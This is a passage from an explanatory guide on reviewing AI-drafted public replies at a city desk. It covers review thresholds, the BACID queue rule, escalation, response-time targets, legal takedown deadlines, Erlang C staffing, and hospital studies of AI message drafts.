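| Low | 700 | 7 | 1% | $1,400 | 4.9 | $980 |
| Medium | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | $400 | 9.1 | $1,820 |
| High | 100 | 30 | 30% | $200 | 21 | $4,200 |

The upper two bands are well above the threshold. Reviewing only those takes 300 reviews and stops about 30 of the 50 flawed drafts, so the desk publishes about 20. Reviewing all 1,000 drafts would reduce that to 15. The extra 700 reviews would cost $1,400, or about $286 for each error stopped, and prevent $980 of harm.

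A desk in this position should not treat the saving as established, because the conclusion is sensitive to the estimates of harm and flaw rate. If a flawed draft did $300 of harm instead of $200, the threshold would fall to just under 1% and the desk should review everything. The flaw rate is also uncertain. Seven flawed drafts in 700 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%, and the original threshold falls within that range.

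The formula also shows why the desk should not use model scores to exempt high-risk drafts from review. Suppose an error about benefits or water safety does $10,000 of harm and a ten-minute review costs $5. With the same catch rate, the threshold is about one flawed draft in 1,400. Before relying on a score to show that a draft's risk is below that threshold, the desk would need to check about 4,200 drafts with similar scores and find no flaws.

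For the second step, *p* becomes the chance that a draft is still flawed after the reviewer has read it, and the other figures describe the specialist's check. If a lawyer's check costs $40 and catches 90% of legal errors that would each do $5,000 of harm, the reviewer should escalate when she thinks the chance of such an error is above about 0.9%. She can't estimate that precisely, but the threshold is low enough that a modest doubt about a legal deadline is enough reason to escalate.

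#### Ranking drafts and combining signals

When the limit is reviewers' time rather than money, the desk can rank drafts by *p* × *c* × *H* divided by the review time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to check 144. It replaced the catch rate with repairability, meaning how clearly the available evidence points to a correction. Nearly all the answers selected by this ranking were wrong, as were nearly all those selected by risk alone. However, the evidence could correct about 102 of the answers selected by the paper's ranking, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

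Despite this improvement, the review-value ranking left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. It also left more harm unaddressed when the researchers weighted errors by severity. They used no human reviewers and counted an error as resolved only if a fixed procedure could repair it. In an approval queue, a reviewer can reject a draft she can't repair, so her chance of noticing the flaw matters more than how easy it is to correct.

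Combining several signals can make the estimate of *p* more accurate. Bachar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was correct, using the language model's internal word probabilities, stated confidence and "inconclusive" answers. When GPT-4o mini judged English posts, combining the signals raised the AUROC from about 0.84 for the best single signal to 0.93. The gains were less consistent on videos in 12 languages, and for one Gemini model the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

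On the English posts, the combined method escalated 148 items, compared with 331 for the cheapest single-signal method. The paper's scores imply that it also caught fewer of the test's 150 errors, about 105 compared with about 117. That could be a good trade in the paper's setting, where a review costs about 64% as much as a missed error. At the city desk, where a review costs $2 and an error costs $200, the single-signal method's 183 extra reviews would cost $366 and could prevent up to $2,400 of harm. The desk could use the same signals, but it would need a much lower threshold.

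The reported savings in dollars are less informative. The formula adds a cost for each missed error and also subtracts the harm of each caught one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It also assumes that human reviewers catch every error sent to them.

### Lykouris and Weng's rule for a busy queue

In the threshold formula, a review always costs $2. But when many items are waiting, adding one more also delays the others. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise moderation systems that don't account for this delay. These systems typically remove posts with a high harmfulness score, keep those with a low score and send the rest to reviewers. They argue that Meta's system, as described in published accounts, largely fits this pattern.

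Their first criticism is that an average score hides how much posts of the same type vary. Suppose positive numbers measure harm and negative numbers measure value. Every type A post scores 0.1, so removing it is always right and a review would change nothing. For type B, nine posts in ten score −2 and the tenth scores 8. The average is −1, which makes the type look safe, but keeping all of them lets through one very harmful post in ten. A threshold that selects averages near zero would send reviewers the type A posts and none of type B.

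The second criticism is that a fixed threshold stays the same however long the queue is. In a quiet hour, reviewers sit idle while the system makes mistakes on posts just outside the middle range. In a busy hour, the system keeps adding posts that reviewers won't reach until most of their audience has seen them.

#### How the BACID rule works

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule called BACID, short for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay. In its basic form, the system already knows how harmfulness varies within each type of post. Time passes in short periods, and the rule works as follows:

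1. When a post arrives, the AI system keeps or removes it provisionally, depending on the average harmfulness of its type.
2. The system calculates the expected loss per period from that decision, *r*. This is the smaller of the expected loss from keeping such a post and the expected loss from removing it. For type B above, *r* is 0.8.
3. It multiplies *r* by the post's lifetime, *ℓ*, the number of periods during which people would view it. The result, *rℓ*, is the loss that an immediate, correct review could avoid.
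4. It counts the posts of the same type already waiting, *Q*, as an estimate of the delay that another one would cause.
5. It admits the post to the queue if *β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*. The weight *β* makes the two sides comparable, and the authors set it to 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.
6. When a reviewer is free, she gets the oldest post from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed. Her decision replaces the provisional one.

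For example, with two types and a longest lifetime of 100 periods, *β* is about 0.07. A post with an expected loss of 0.4 per period and a lifetime of 100 periods has a value of about 2.8, so the system admits it if no more than two posts of its type are waiting. If its lifetime were ten periods, its value would be about 0.28, and the system would admit it only if no posts of its type were waiting.

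#### What they prove

The authors measure a rule by its regret, its average loss beyond that of an idealised system with the same review capacity but little or no delay. They show that two simple policies can do badly, using an example in which one post arrives every period and a reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. Reviewing nothing leaves the AI system's mistakes in place, while trying to review everything makes the queue grow without limit, and most posts reach the end of their lifetimes unreviewed. Regret grows in proportion to a post's lifetime under both policies.

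With BACID, regret grows no faster than the square root of the longest lifetime if the other conditions stay the same. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, the upper limit on regret grows about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also construct a case in which no rule from a broad class can improve on square-root growth. These results describe how regret grows, so a desk can't use them to estimate how many errors it would publish.

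In a simulation with 500,000 periods and a staff that alternated between nine reviewers and two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five other policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to changing arrivals and staffing but not to the current queue length.

When the system also has to learn how harmful each type of post is, it learns only from reviewed posts, so it may never correct a wrong estimate for a type that reviewers don't see. In one of the paper's examples, 95% of videos are harmful, but the queue for text posts is always longer and takes all the reviewers' time. The system never learns that the videos are harmful and keeps publishing them. The authors solve this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post from a type whose estimate is still uncertain. A desk can apply the same idea by having reviewers regularly read some drafts that no trigger selected.

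#### Using the idea for drafts

The proofs assume that reviewers always see a post's true harmfulness. If reviewers catch only 70% of flaws, a review avoids less harm than BACID calculates, and the system will admit too many items. Lykouris and Weng leave imperfect reviewers as an open question. They also assume a known lifetime for each post and constant harm per period, but a wrong notice about Monday's opening hours does most of its harm before Monday is over.

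The harm from waiting also differs. In the paper's model, a post stays up or down while it waits, so a mistaken decision continues to do harm. A draft awaiting approval is not yet public, so delay does harm by leaving people without the information. More seriously, BACID lets the AI system's decision stand when the queue is too long. For drafts, that would mean publishing them unread, which the city desk should never allow for high-risk subjects.

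For low-risk drafts, the desk could add an estimated cost of delay, *D*, to the threshold formula and review an item if *p* × *c* × *H* > *R* + *D*. If a new item would delay the others at a cost of $8, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 1.4% to about 7%. The desk would then stop reviewing the medium-risk band, where 6.5% of drafts are flawed, until the queue shortened. Lykouris and Weng's guarantees don't extend to this simple adaptation.

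### What an escalation must carry

Suppose a resident asks how long she has to appeal a parking fine. The AI system drafts a reply saying 28 days, which matches the city's web page, but the letter she attached says 21. The reviewer can't tell which is right and sends the draft to the city's lawyer. If the reviewer wrote only "please check", the lawyer would have to find the discrepancy again.

An escalation should start with the reason, such as "The web page and the penalty letter give different deadlines." Automated escalations should also give a reason, such as "Contains a legal deadline", rather than a score like "confidence 62%", so that the lawyer knows where to look.

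He also needs the **evidence**: the resident's question, the draft, both documents with the conflicting passages marked, and a note of what the reviewer has checked. If she leaves out the letter, he may approve the draft because it matches the web page that the AI system relied on.

The item needs a **named decider**, with a deputy for absences, because in a shared mailbox each lawyer can assume that another is handling it. The decider must also have the authority to settle the question, so if the city has no clear rule, the item should go to whoever can make one.

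Finally, the escalation needs a **default**, the expiry rule for that item. Publishing the draft would be dangerous, but holding it without replying could make the resident miss her deadline. A better default would be to send her a short reply, pre-approved by a lawyer, telling her to treat the earlier date as the deadline until the city confirms the correct one.

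## Setting response-time targets

The lawyer who receives the parking-fine question also needs to know when his answer is due. "Reply promptly" is not a response-time target, since nobody can tell whether the desk has met it. For medium-risk drafts, the city desk could write:

"Reviewers decide on at least 90% of drafts within one hour of their entering the queue, and on all of them within three hours, counting only the hours from 9:00 to 17:00 on working days."

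A manager can check this against the queue's time records once the desk has defined how the clock works.

### When the clock runs

Suppose a resident's question arrives at 9:00 and the AI draft enters the queue at 9:02. A reviewer opens it at 9:40 and approves it at 9:44. The response time is 44 minutes from the question, 42 from the draft's arrival in the queue and 4 from when the reviewer opened it. The 4-minute figure covers only handling time, so it could stay low however long the queue grew. The reviewers' clock should start when the draft enters the queue, since they can't act before then, but the desk should also record the 44 minutes that the resident waited.

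The clock should stop when someone approves the draft or rejects it for good. It should keep running during escalation, because otherwise a reviewer could meet her target by passing a hard question to the lawyer just before the deadline. If she sends a draft back for the AI system to rewrite, the new version should keep the original start time.

Sometimes a reviewer has to ask a question before she can decide. The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online covers a similar case. National authorities can order a hosting service, a company that stores what its users post, to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order. If the order contains obvious errors or too little information, the company must promptly ask for clarification, and the hour starts when the clarification arrives. The city desk could likewise stop the clock while it waits for a document from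 a resident. It should keep the clock running while it waits for its own lawyer. It should also report total times with the pauses included, because reviewers could easily avoid missing a target by asking an unnecessary question.

If the desk counts only working hours, a draft can fall due after its answer has stopped being useful. If a resident asks at 16:30 on Friday whether the recycling centre is open on Monday, a public holiday, the one-hour target expires at 9:30 on Tuesday. Such drafts therefore need a second due time, the last working moment when the answer is still useful, and the earlier of the two should apply. In this case it is 17:00 on Friday. For safety warnings, the target must also count hours at night, and staff must be available then to meet it. Similarly, the EU regulation's recitals call for companies exposed to terrorist content to have contact points that authorities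 can reach at any time.

Finally, response-time figures must include drafts still awaiting a decision. Suppose reviewers receive 100 drafts, decide 76 on time and 4 late, and still have the other 20 waiting past their due time. They met the target for 95% of the drafts they decided, but for only 76% of those they received.

### Why an average is not enough

In this invented example, 20 drafts arrive on each of three days:

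| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 20 drafts wait 30 minutes | 16 wait 10 minutes, 4 wait 110 | 19 wait 10 minutes, 1 waits 410 |
| Average wait | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decided within an hour | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| Longest wait | 30 minutes | 110 minutes | 410 minutes |

The average response time is the same every day. A target of 90% of drafts within an hour exposes the problem on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, when one resident waits almost seven hours. Only a maximum response time, such as three hours for every draft, catches that delay.

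A UK commitment by the social media platform X has the same gap. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, accepted X's promise to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months. The promise covers content that people report through X's dedicated UK tool. Tabahriti reported for Reuters that X must also review at least 85% of these reports within 48 hours. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report. If X reviewed 85% of reports in 12 hours each, the other 15% could take 92 hours on average and X would still meet both conditions. To find out whether such waits occur, regulators would need data on the longest waits as well as the two promised figures.

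### Priority classes

A priority class determines which draft a reviewer opens next. It differs from a risk class, which determines how closely someone must check the draft. A reply about housing benefit is high risk but can often wait until the afternoon, while a notice that a road will close in an hour is medium risk and urgent.

Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* recommends that large platforms, and those with several kinds of risk, write a policy for the order of review that takes into account how many people might see an item, how severe the harm could be and how likely the content is to be illegal. A desk can apply the first two factors to drafts by asking how many people are waiting for the information and what they would suffer without it. The third factor doesn't carry over, because platforms have reason to review a probably illegal post early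 when it may already be doing harm in public, whereas a draft that is probably wrong does no harm while it waits. A high chance of error is therefore a reason to check a draft more closely, but not sooner.

If reviewers always take the highest class first, low-priority drafts can starve, meaning they wait as long as more urgent drafts keep arriving. Suppose the city desk ranks drafts by risk class alone, and a storm doubles the arrivals in the upper two classes. Each hour now brings six high-risk drafts that take 10 minutes each and 30 medium-risk drafts that take 4 minutes each. Reviewing them takes 180 minutes, which is all the time the three reviewers have. Nobody opens the low-risk drafts, and after four hours 48 are waiting, perhaps including a notice that tonight's concert has moved to another hall.

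An age limit prevents this by moving a draft up once it has waited too long. Reviewers can apply one simply by taking safety warnings first and everything else in order of due time. If low-risk drafts have a four-hour target, one that arrives at 9:00 is due at 13:00, so it goes ahead of a medium-risk draft that arrives at 12:05 with a one-hour target and is due at 13:05. Reordering doesn't add reviewer time, however. The twelve low-risk drafts that arrive each hour take 30 minutes to review, which is enough time to review seven medium-risk ones, so in a long storm some drafts will be late in any order.

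### What happens when time runs out

The desk can choose between four main expiry rules for a draft that passes its outer limit undecided:

| Expiry rule | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the draft | Nothing until someone decides | The information may become useless |
| Send it to a second reviewer | A checked reply, somewhat later | No help if every reviewer is behind |
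| Publish a safe fallback | A general text that a person approved in advance | It may not answer the question |
| Publish the draft | The full draft, on time | No person has checked it |

Holding a draft makes sense when an error would do more harm than a delay. Someone should check a held draft again for facts that have changed, since a notice that a road "will close at three" is out of date after three. A second reviewer helps when the first is absent or stuck, but the draft should go to someone outside the ordinary queue, such as a supervisor, or it will just wait in another queue.

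A safe fallback must be true whatever the answer turns out to be. For the recycling question, the desk could have sent "Hours may change on public holidays. Please call the centre before you travel." That would have saved the resident a wasted trip, even without answering the question. The desk should still count the original draft as late, because otherwise it could meet every target by sending fallbacks.

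If the system publishes a draft automatically when its review deadline passes, nobody checks it before publication. Suppose 30 medium-risk drafts expire on a busy afternoon. At the city desk's usual rate, two of them are flawed. Reviewers with a 75% catch rate would have let through 0.5 flawed drafts on average, but automatic publication lets through both. The true number of flawed drafts could well be higher, because reviewers tend to put off difficult drafts, so those are the most likely to expire.

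The rule also hides how far reviewers have fallen behind, because every draft appears on time and the desk's speed record looks perfect. The further behind they fall, the more drafts the desk publishes unread. A reviewer can even approve a draft by not responding to it. In the EU, the desk would also have to label as AI-generated any public-interest text it published without review.

### Deadlines in law and official codes

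Several official rules set deadlines for removing online content that is already public, or for reviewing reports about it. None of them sets a deadline for approving drafts, so a publisher should not copy their numbers, although their wording is more useful.

The EU's one-hour limit for terrorist content, which is in force, is the shortest. It is also the least comparable to a reviewer's task, because the authority has already judged the content and the company mainly has to carry out the decision. The authority's order must give the exact web address and explain why the material counts as terrorist content. Two of the EU's rules are worth borrowing. The company must report when it removed the material, which lets the authority check the deadline. An authority must also normally give a company at least 12 hours' notice of the procedures and deadlines before sending its first order. The city's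 lawyer should likewise know his target before he receives the first urgent question.

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the person's consent, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each request a report number and sending status updates. A city could easily do the same for residents' questions and use the number to link every redraft to the original start time.

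Britain is introducing a similar deadline. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, creates a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. In November Ofcom (2026) proposed code measures that would require platforms to remove reported images "as soon as reasonably practicable", and no later than 48 hours after the report. The consultation runs until 20 January 2027, so the wording may change. It is sensible to state both the expected speed and the limit, because people can come to treat a limit as the normal time if it is stated alone.

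Under the EU's revised code of conduct on hate speech, platforms promise only their best efforts to review at least two thirds of certain notices within 24 hours (European Commission, 2025). These notices come from Monitoring Reporters, public or non-profit bodies with expertise in illegal hate speech. The European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) lists Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube among the signatories and says that the code became part of the Digital Services Act framework on 20 January 2025. On its own, the two-thirds target sets no time limit for the remaining third. However, the Monitoring Reporters also track how platforms handle their notices, so the public does not have to rely entirely on the platforms' own figures.

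Ofcom's codes, issued on 24 February 2025, offer the best model for a publisher. They recommend that large and multi-risk platforms set and record targets for the speed and accuracy of their decisions. Platforms should balance the two and measure their performance against both, but Ofcom lets them choose the numbers. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) adds a measure on detecting intimate images and leaves this recommendation unchanged. Ofcom submitted further draft amendments on 16 November 2026.

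### How time pressure affects accuracy

People generally make more mistakes when they have to decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Ofcom's recommendation assumes this trade-off but doesn't quantify it. Nor can we work out from the general pattern how much accuracy would fall for public notices, because that depends on the task. A reviewer may need only seconds to compare a telephone number with a directory, but several minutes to find a missing holiday notice.

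Time pressure can also change which mistakes people make. The EU regulation's recitals say that penalties should not encourage companies to remove material that isn't terrorist content, since a company that fears a fine for lateness has a reason to remove material before checking it properly. In an approval queue, pressure probably leads reviewers to let more errors through instead, because approving a draft takes one click and correcting it takes minutes.

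A reviewer can meet a short target without rushing. If a draft waits 30 minutes and she then spends 4 minutes checking it, she has met a one-hour target. Speed and care conflict when too many drafts are close to their due times. Suppose three drafts are due in five minutes and each needs a four-minute check. She can give each one 100 seconds, or check one properly and let two be late. The desk should tell her in advance to choose the second option, because the records show late drafts but not hurried checks.

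The desk should not require reviewers to decide every draft within the ordinary target. Allowing one in ten to take longer gives them time for hard cases. Before shortening a target, the manager should compare the share of problems reviewers catch in quiet and busy hours. If that share already falls when the queue is long, a shorter target will probably lower it further unless the desk adds reviewers or reduces the number of drafts.

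### Targets for the city desk

The table below gives each of the desk's risk classes a time target and a quality target. It splits the high-risk class in two, because a safety warning is far more urgent than most questions about benefits. The numbers are invented starting points, and the desk should adjust them once it has measured its own waiting times and catch rates.

| Class | Time target | Outer limit | Hours counted | At the outer limit | Minimum catch rate |
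|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk: safety warnings | 90% within 20 minutes | 40 minutes | All hours | Duty manager takes over; pre-approved general warning goes out | 90% |
| High risk: benefits and legal deadlines | 90% within 4 hours | 8 hours | Desk hours | Hold the draft; send a pre-approved reply; supervisor finds a decider | 90% |
| Medium risk | 90% within 1 hour | 3 hours | Desk hours | Send a safe fallback; supervisor takes the draft | 75% |
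| Low risk | 90% within 4 hours | 8 hours | Desk hours | Supervisor decides, or drops the draft if the event has passed | 60% |

A class passes only if it meets its time target, its outer limit and its minimum catch rate. The desk should judge this over at least a month, because it handles only 24 high-risk drafts a day and three late ones would miss a 90% target. The 20-minute target is tight because a high-risk check takes 10 minutes, leaving 10 for waiting. Whether three reviewers can meet it depends on how unevenly the drafts arrive.

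With twelve flawed drafts a day, the desk would miss three at these catch rates, the same number as with a 75% catch rate in every class. But it would publish a flawed high-risk draft about once every five days instead of every other day, in exchange for a few more mistakes about concerts and book sales.

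## Staffing the queue and limiting reviewer load

The city desk can meet these targets only if its reviewers have more time than the average workload requires. Drafts arrive unevenly, and a reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't save those minutes for a rush at eleven.

Utilisation depends on the arrival rate (the number of drafts entering the queue each hour), the mean handling time and the number of reviewers:

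utilisation = arrivals per hour × mean handling time in minutes / (number of reviewers × 60)

For the city desk, this gives the two thirds calculated earlier. The desk should use the mean handling time here rather than the median, because a few very long checks can take up much of a day without changing the median.

Little's law connects the length of the queue to the wait:

average number of drafts waiting = arrivals per hour × average wait in hours

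If a manager counts the queue at random moments over a month and finds an average of ten drafts waiting, and 30 drafts arrive an hour, the average wait is 20 minutes. This calculation uses Little's law, which holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of work, provided the queue is not growing over the period. The manager can also use the result to check the desk's time records. If the records show an average wait of 5 minutes when the count implies 20, they probably leave out drafts still awaiting a decision.

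### The Erlang C formula

The Erlang C formula, long used in call centres, can predict how long drafts would wait if more of them arrived or a reviewer left, which Little's law can't. Let *λ* be the number of drafts arriving per hour, *μ* the number that one reviewer can decide per hour, and *k* the number of reviewers. The workload *a* = *λ*/*μ* is the number of reviewers the drafts would keep busy all the time. At the city desk *μ* is 15, so 30 arrivals an hour give a workload of 2.

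The formula compares the situations in which at least one reviewer is free (*S*) with those in which all are busy (*B*):

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᵏ⁻¹/(*k* − 1)!

*B* = *a*ᵏ / (*k*! × (1 − *a*/*k*))

chance that a draft has to wait = *B* / (*S* + *B*)

With three reviewers and a workload of 2, *S* is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and *B* is 8 / (6 × 1/3) = 4, so the chance of waiting is 4/9, or 44%. Two more results follow, which *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026), a paper on computer networks, derives in an appendix:

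mean wait = chance of waiting / (*kμ* − *λ*)

chance of waiting longer than *t* hours = chance of waiting × e^(−(*kμ* − *λ*)*t*)

The quantity *kμ* − *λ* is the desk's spare capacity, which is 15 drafts an hour in this example. The mean wait is therefore 0.44/15 of an hour, or 1.8 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for busier days, counting the wait until a reviewer opens the draft:

| Arrivals an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Opened within 15 minutes | Average number waiting |
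|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 1.8 minutes | 99% | 0.9 |
| 40 | 89% | 9.6 minutes | 77% | 6.4 |
| 44 | 98% | 57 minutes | 25% | 42 |

Going from 40 to 44 arrivals an hour adds only 10% more work, but it reduces spare capacity from five drafts an hour to one and makes the mean wait six times as long. A desk whose three reviewers are busy 89% of the time has almost no room for more work, though its manager may think it has a little.

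The figures are long-run averages. A desk that started each morning with an empty queue and received 44 drafts an hour would close before its average wait reached 57 minutes. But if it left drafts overnight, each busy day would start with a longer queue.

Larger teams can run closer to full capacity. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) describes a rule from call-centre research that sets the number of staff at *a* + *β*√*a*, where *a* is the workload and a higher *β* gives shorter waits. With *β* at 0.7, the city desk's workload of 2 requires three reviewers. A desk with ten times the drafts has a workload of 20 and needs 23 reviewers rather than 30. They would be busy 87% of the time, yet about 42% of drafts would wait, a slightly smaller share than at the small desk. A small desk that copies a large platform's utilisation target will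 therefore have much longer waits.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Erlang C makes several assumptions, none of which is quite true at a public desk. It assumes that drafts arrive at random at a constant average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short checks and a few long ones), and that every reviewer can take any draft. It also assumes that reviewers are always available and that no draft leaves the queue undecided.

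Overestimating reviewers' availability causes the largest error here. If interruptions such as breaks and questions from colleagues take nine minutes of every hour, reviewers are available 85% of the time and the team can decide about 38 drafts an hour instead of 45. At 40 arrivals an hour, the backlog then grows by nearly two drafts an hour, or 14 over an eight-hour day. The wait has no stable average because it grows for as long as drafts arrive at that rate. A manager who entered 45 in the formula would expect a wait of under ten minutes. Even at 30 arrivals an hour, the mean wait rises from 1.8 to roughly 4.5 minutes, if we treat the interruptions as slower work.

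Arrivals also vary during the day, so a backlog can form even though the daily average of 30 drafts an hour is below what three reviewers can handle. Suppose 60 of the desk's 240 drafts arrive between nine and ten, after residents have read their post. Three reviewers who were always available would decide 45 of them by ten o'clock and have 15 waiting, so the next draft would wait 20 minutes.

#### Long checks and returning errors

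Variable handling times lengthen the queue even if the mean stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, examine this effect in teams that use AI drafts. They treat the team as a single server, for which

mean wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × mean handling time

Here *ρ* is utilisation and *v* is the variance of the handling times divided by the square of their mean. *v* is 0 if every check takes equally long, and 1 under Erlang C's assumption. For several reviewers, multiplying the Erlang C wait by (1 + *v*)/2 gives a reasonable approximation.

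If every draft at the city desk took exactly its class's usual 10, 4 or 2.5 minutes, *v* would be about 0.3 and waits would be a third shorter than in the table. But if four drafts a day each took an hour and the other 236 took three minutes, the mean would still be about four minutes and waits would roughly double. The desk could avoid much of that increase by taking drafts that need long research out of the ordinary queue and giving them to someone who isn't on review duty.

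Bartolucci and Vivo also count the work that returns when a reviewer misses an error. In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain a missed error that someone must repair later. The average time per task, including repairs, falls to 51 minutes, while *v* rises from 0.1 to 1.25. By their formula, if a task arrives every two hours on average, it waits about 42 minutes with AI drafts and 33 without. AI drafts shorten the wait only above about three tasks every four hours, when people working by hand would be close to their limit. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace.

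AI drafting reduces a desk's total workload only if checking plus expected repairs takes less time than writing by hand, so the desk has to measure all three. If the city desk publishes three flawed drafts a day and each takes half an hour to correct and explain, the repairs add 90 minutes and raise utilisation from 67% to 73%.

#### Drafts that leave, and reviewers who can't take them

Some callers hang up before anyone answers, which shortens the queue for the rest. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a busy call centre where 3.1% of callers gave up and the average wait was 3.7 seconds instead of 8.8. Drafts that expire have the same effect on a review queue. A short average wait could therefore mean that the desk is well staffed, or that drafts expire before anyone reviews them.

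Differences in skill can matter more. Suppose only one reviewer knows enough to approve the 24 high-risk drafts a day. Three arrive an hour and she can decide six, so she is busy half the time. By the same formula, the mean wait is 10 minutes, and she opens only about 70% of the drafts within 10 minutes. If she took the drafts in order, the desk would miss its 20-minute target for safety warnings even though its total utilisation looked comfortable. If a storm doubled the high-risk drafts, she would have no spare time and her queue would keep growing. Training a second person for these drafts would help more than adding a general reviewer.

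### How Facebook simulated its queues

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), written entirely by Facebook employees, gives several reasons why the company considered standard queueing formulas unsuitable for its moderation work. Arrival and decision rates changed over time, and the company did not always have enough reviewers for the volume. The harm from a waiting post depended on how many people would see it and on its severity, which nobody knew before the review.

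Their simulator, QUEST, instead re-ran a past period using records of real jobs, including when each one arrived and how long a reviewer had spent on it. It also used reviewers' log-in and log-out times and the types of jobs each was qualified to take. When a simulated reviewer became free, she got the highest-priority job that matched her skills. Jobs could move to another queue, or pause and return later, as some videos did. Facebook's staff could then change one thing, such as the number of reviewers, and run the same period again. They preferred this to a live experiment because reviewers worked on several queues, so a change to one queue would have affected the others.

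Logged-in reviewers are not always working, so the team measured availability by subtracting idle time, which it estimated from periods without mouse or keyboard activity. The city desk needs a similar correction, or a draft left open over lunch will be recorded as an hour-long check. Reviewers can press a pause button, so the desk doesn't need to monitor their keyboards.

Makhijani and colleagues tested what would happen if a group of reviewers in Texas took over an additional queue. The work would rise from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, against 1,660 hours of reviewer time. Utilisation would rise from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time from arrival to decision from 189 to 1,343 seconds. About 3% more work would therefore make jobs take about seven times as long. The paper disguises some values in its charts and presents them as showing only directions, so the pattern is more reliable than the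 exact times. The pattern agrees with Erlang C, including its prediction that a large team can be very busy and still respond quickly until it has almost no spare time.

QUEST also compared ways of dividing reviewers between groups of queues. Under strict ranking, reviewers took the most important group first. The alternative reserved 40% of assignments for a less important group. Strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but reserving assignments did better when more reviewers were available. A desk may therefore need a different rule when half its staff are ill than on a normal day.

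Later researchers have returned to formulas for one part of the problem, choosing which post to review next. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) proposes a near-optimal rule for making that choice when posts' future views are uncertain. The rule does not help decide how many reviewers are needed.

The city desk can build a much smaller simulation from a month of arrival times, handling times and staff rotas. It should first check that the simulation reproduces the waits residents had. If it does, the desk can simulate a storm or the loss of a reviewer and see which targets it would miss.

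### The measured load in patient messaging

All these calculations need a realistic handling time, which few publishers have measured. Bergens Tidende's figure of a few seconds to two minutes, for example, is an editor's guess about reporters who already know the story. Hospitals have better records because their messaging systems log what staff do.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the logs of 75 professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff could start from an AI draft or ignore it, and they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the share used from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

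A second result from New York, a saving of about 20 seconds per message, comes from the same study, so it is not independent support. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* attributes the saving to research in the same journal. *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, gives the same ten months and the same 19.4%. It reports a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. The 24-second difference is 6.76% of 355, the same reduction as in Mandal and colleagues' abstract.

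The saving is small, and staff chose which drafts to use, so they may have picked easy messages that would have been quicker anyway. Looking at unused drafts also takes time, which can easily cancel the saving. If a doctor looks at 100 drafts and starts from 19 of them, saving 24 seconds each time, she saves 456 seconds. Glancing at the other 81 for six seconds each takes 486 seconds. This calculation is rough, because medians don't add up as averages do.

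Other hospital studies also give little reason to expect large time savings. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no change in the time staff spent reading, writing or replying, although staff reported a lower task load and less emotional exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that time savings in live use were inconsistent and nearly all drafts needed edits. Feeling less burdened benefits staff, but managers can't include it in the utilisation formula.

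#### Dartmouth's estimate of editing

In the Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested drafts on three sets totaling 700 messages, 100 of which were partly synthetic. The study included 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but the researchers used about 144,000 of them to train models. No clinician edited a draft in live use, and nobody timed any editing.

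A language model compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to delete and add. The researchers combined the two estimates into one score. With the best commercial model, only 20% of the draft's content matched the clinician's reply, but the draft contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. The researchers conclude that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

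Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced editing by 24%, so the best AI drafts did about as well as a colleague's. This also suggests that the score overstates the work, because it counts every difference from one particular reply as an edit, even though a clinician might happily send a different reply that was just as good.

In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, says that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it. He guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors had to edit less than 30%. The researchers have not yet measured actual editing time, so the study supports conclusions about how much drafts differ from what clinicians write but provides only weak evidence about hours of work.

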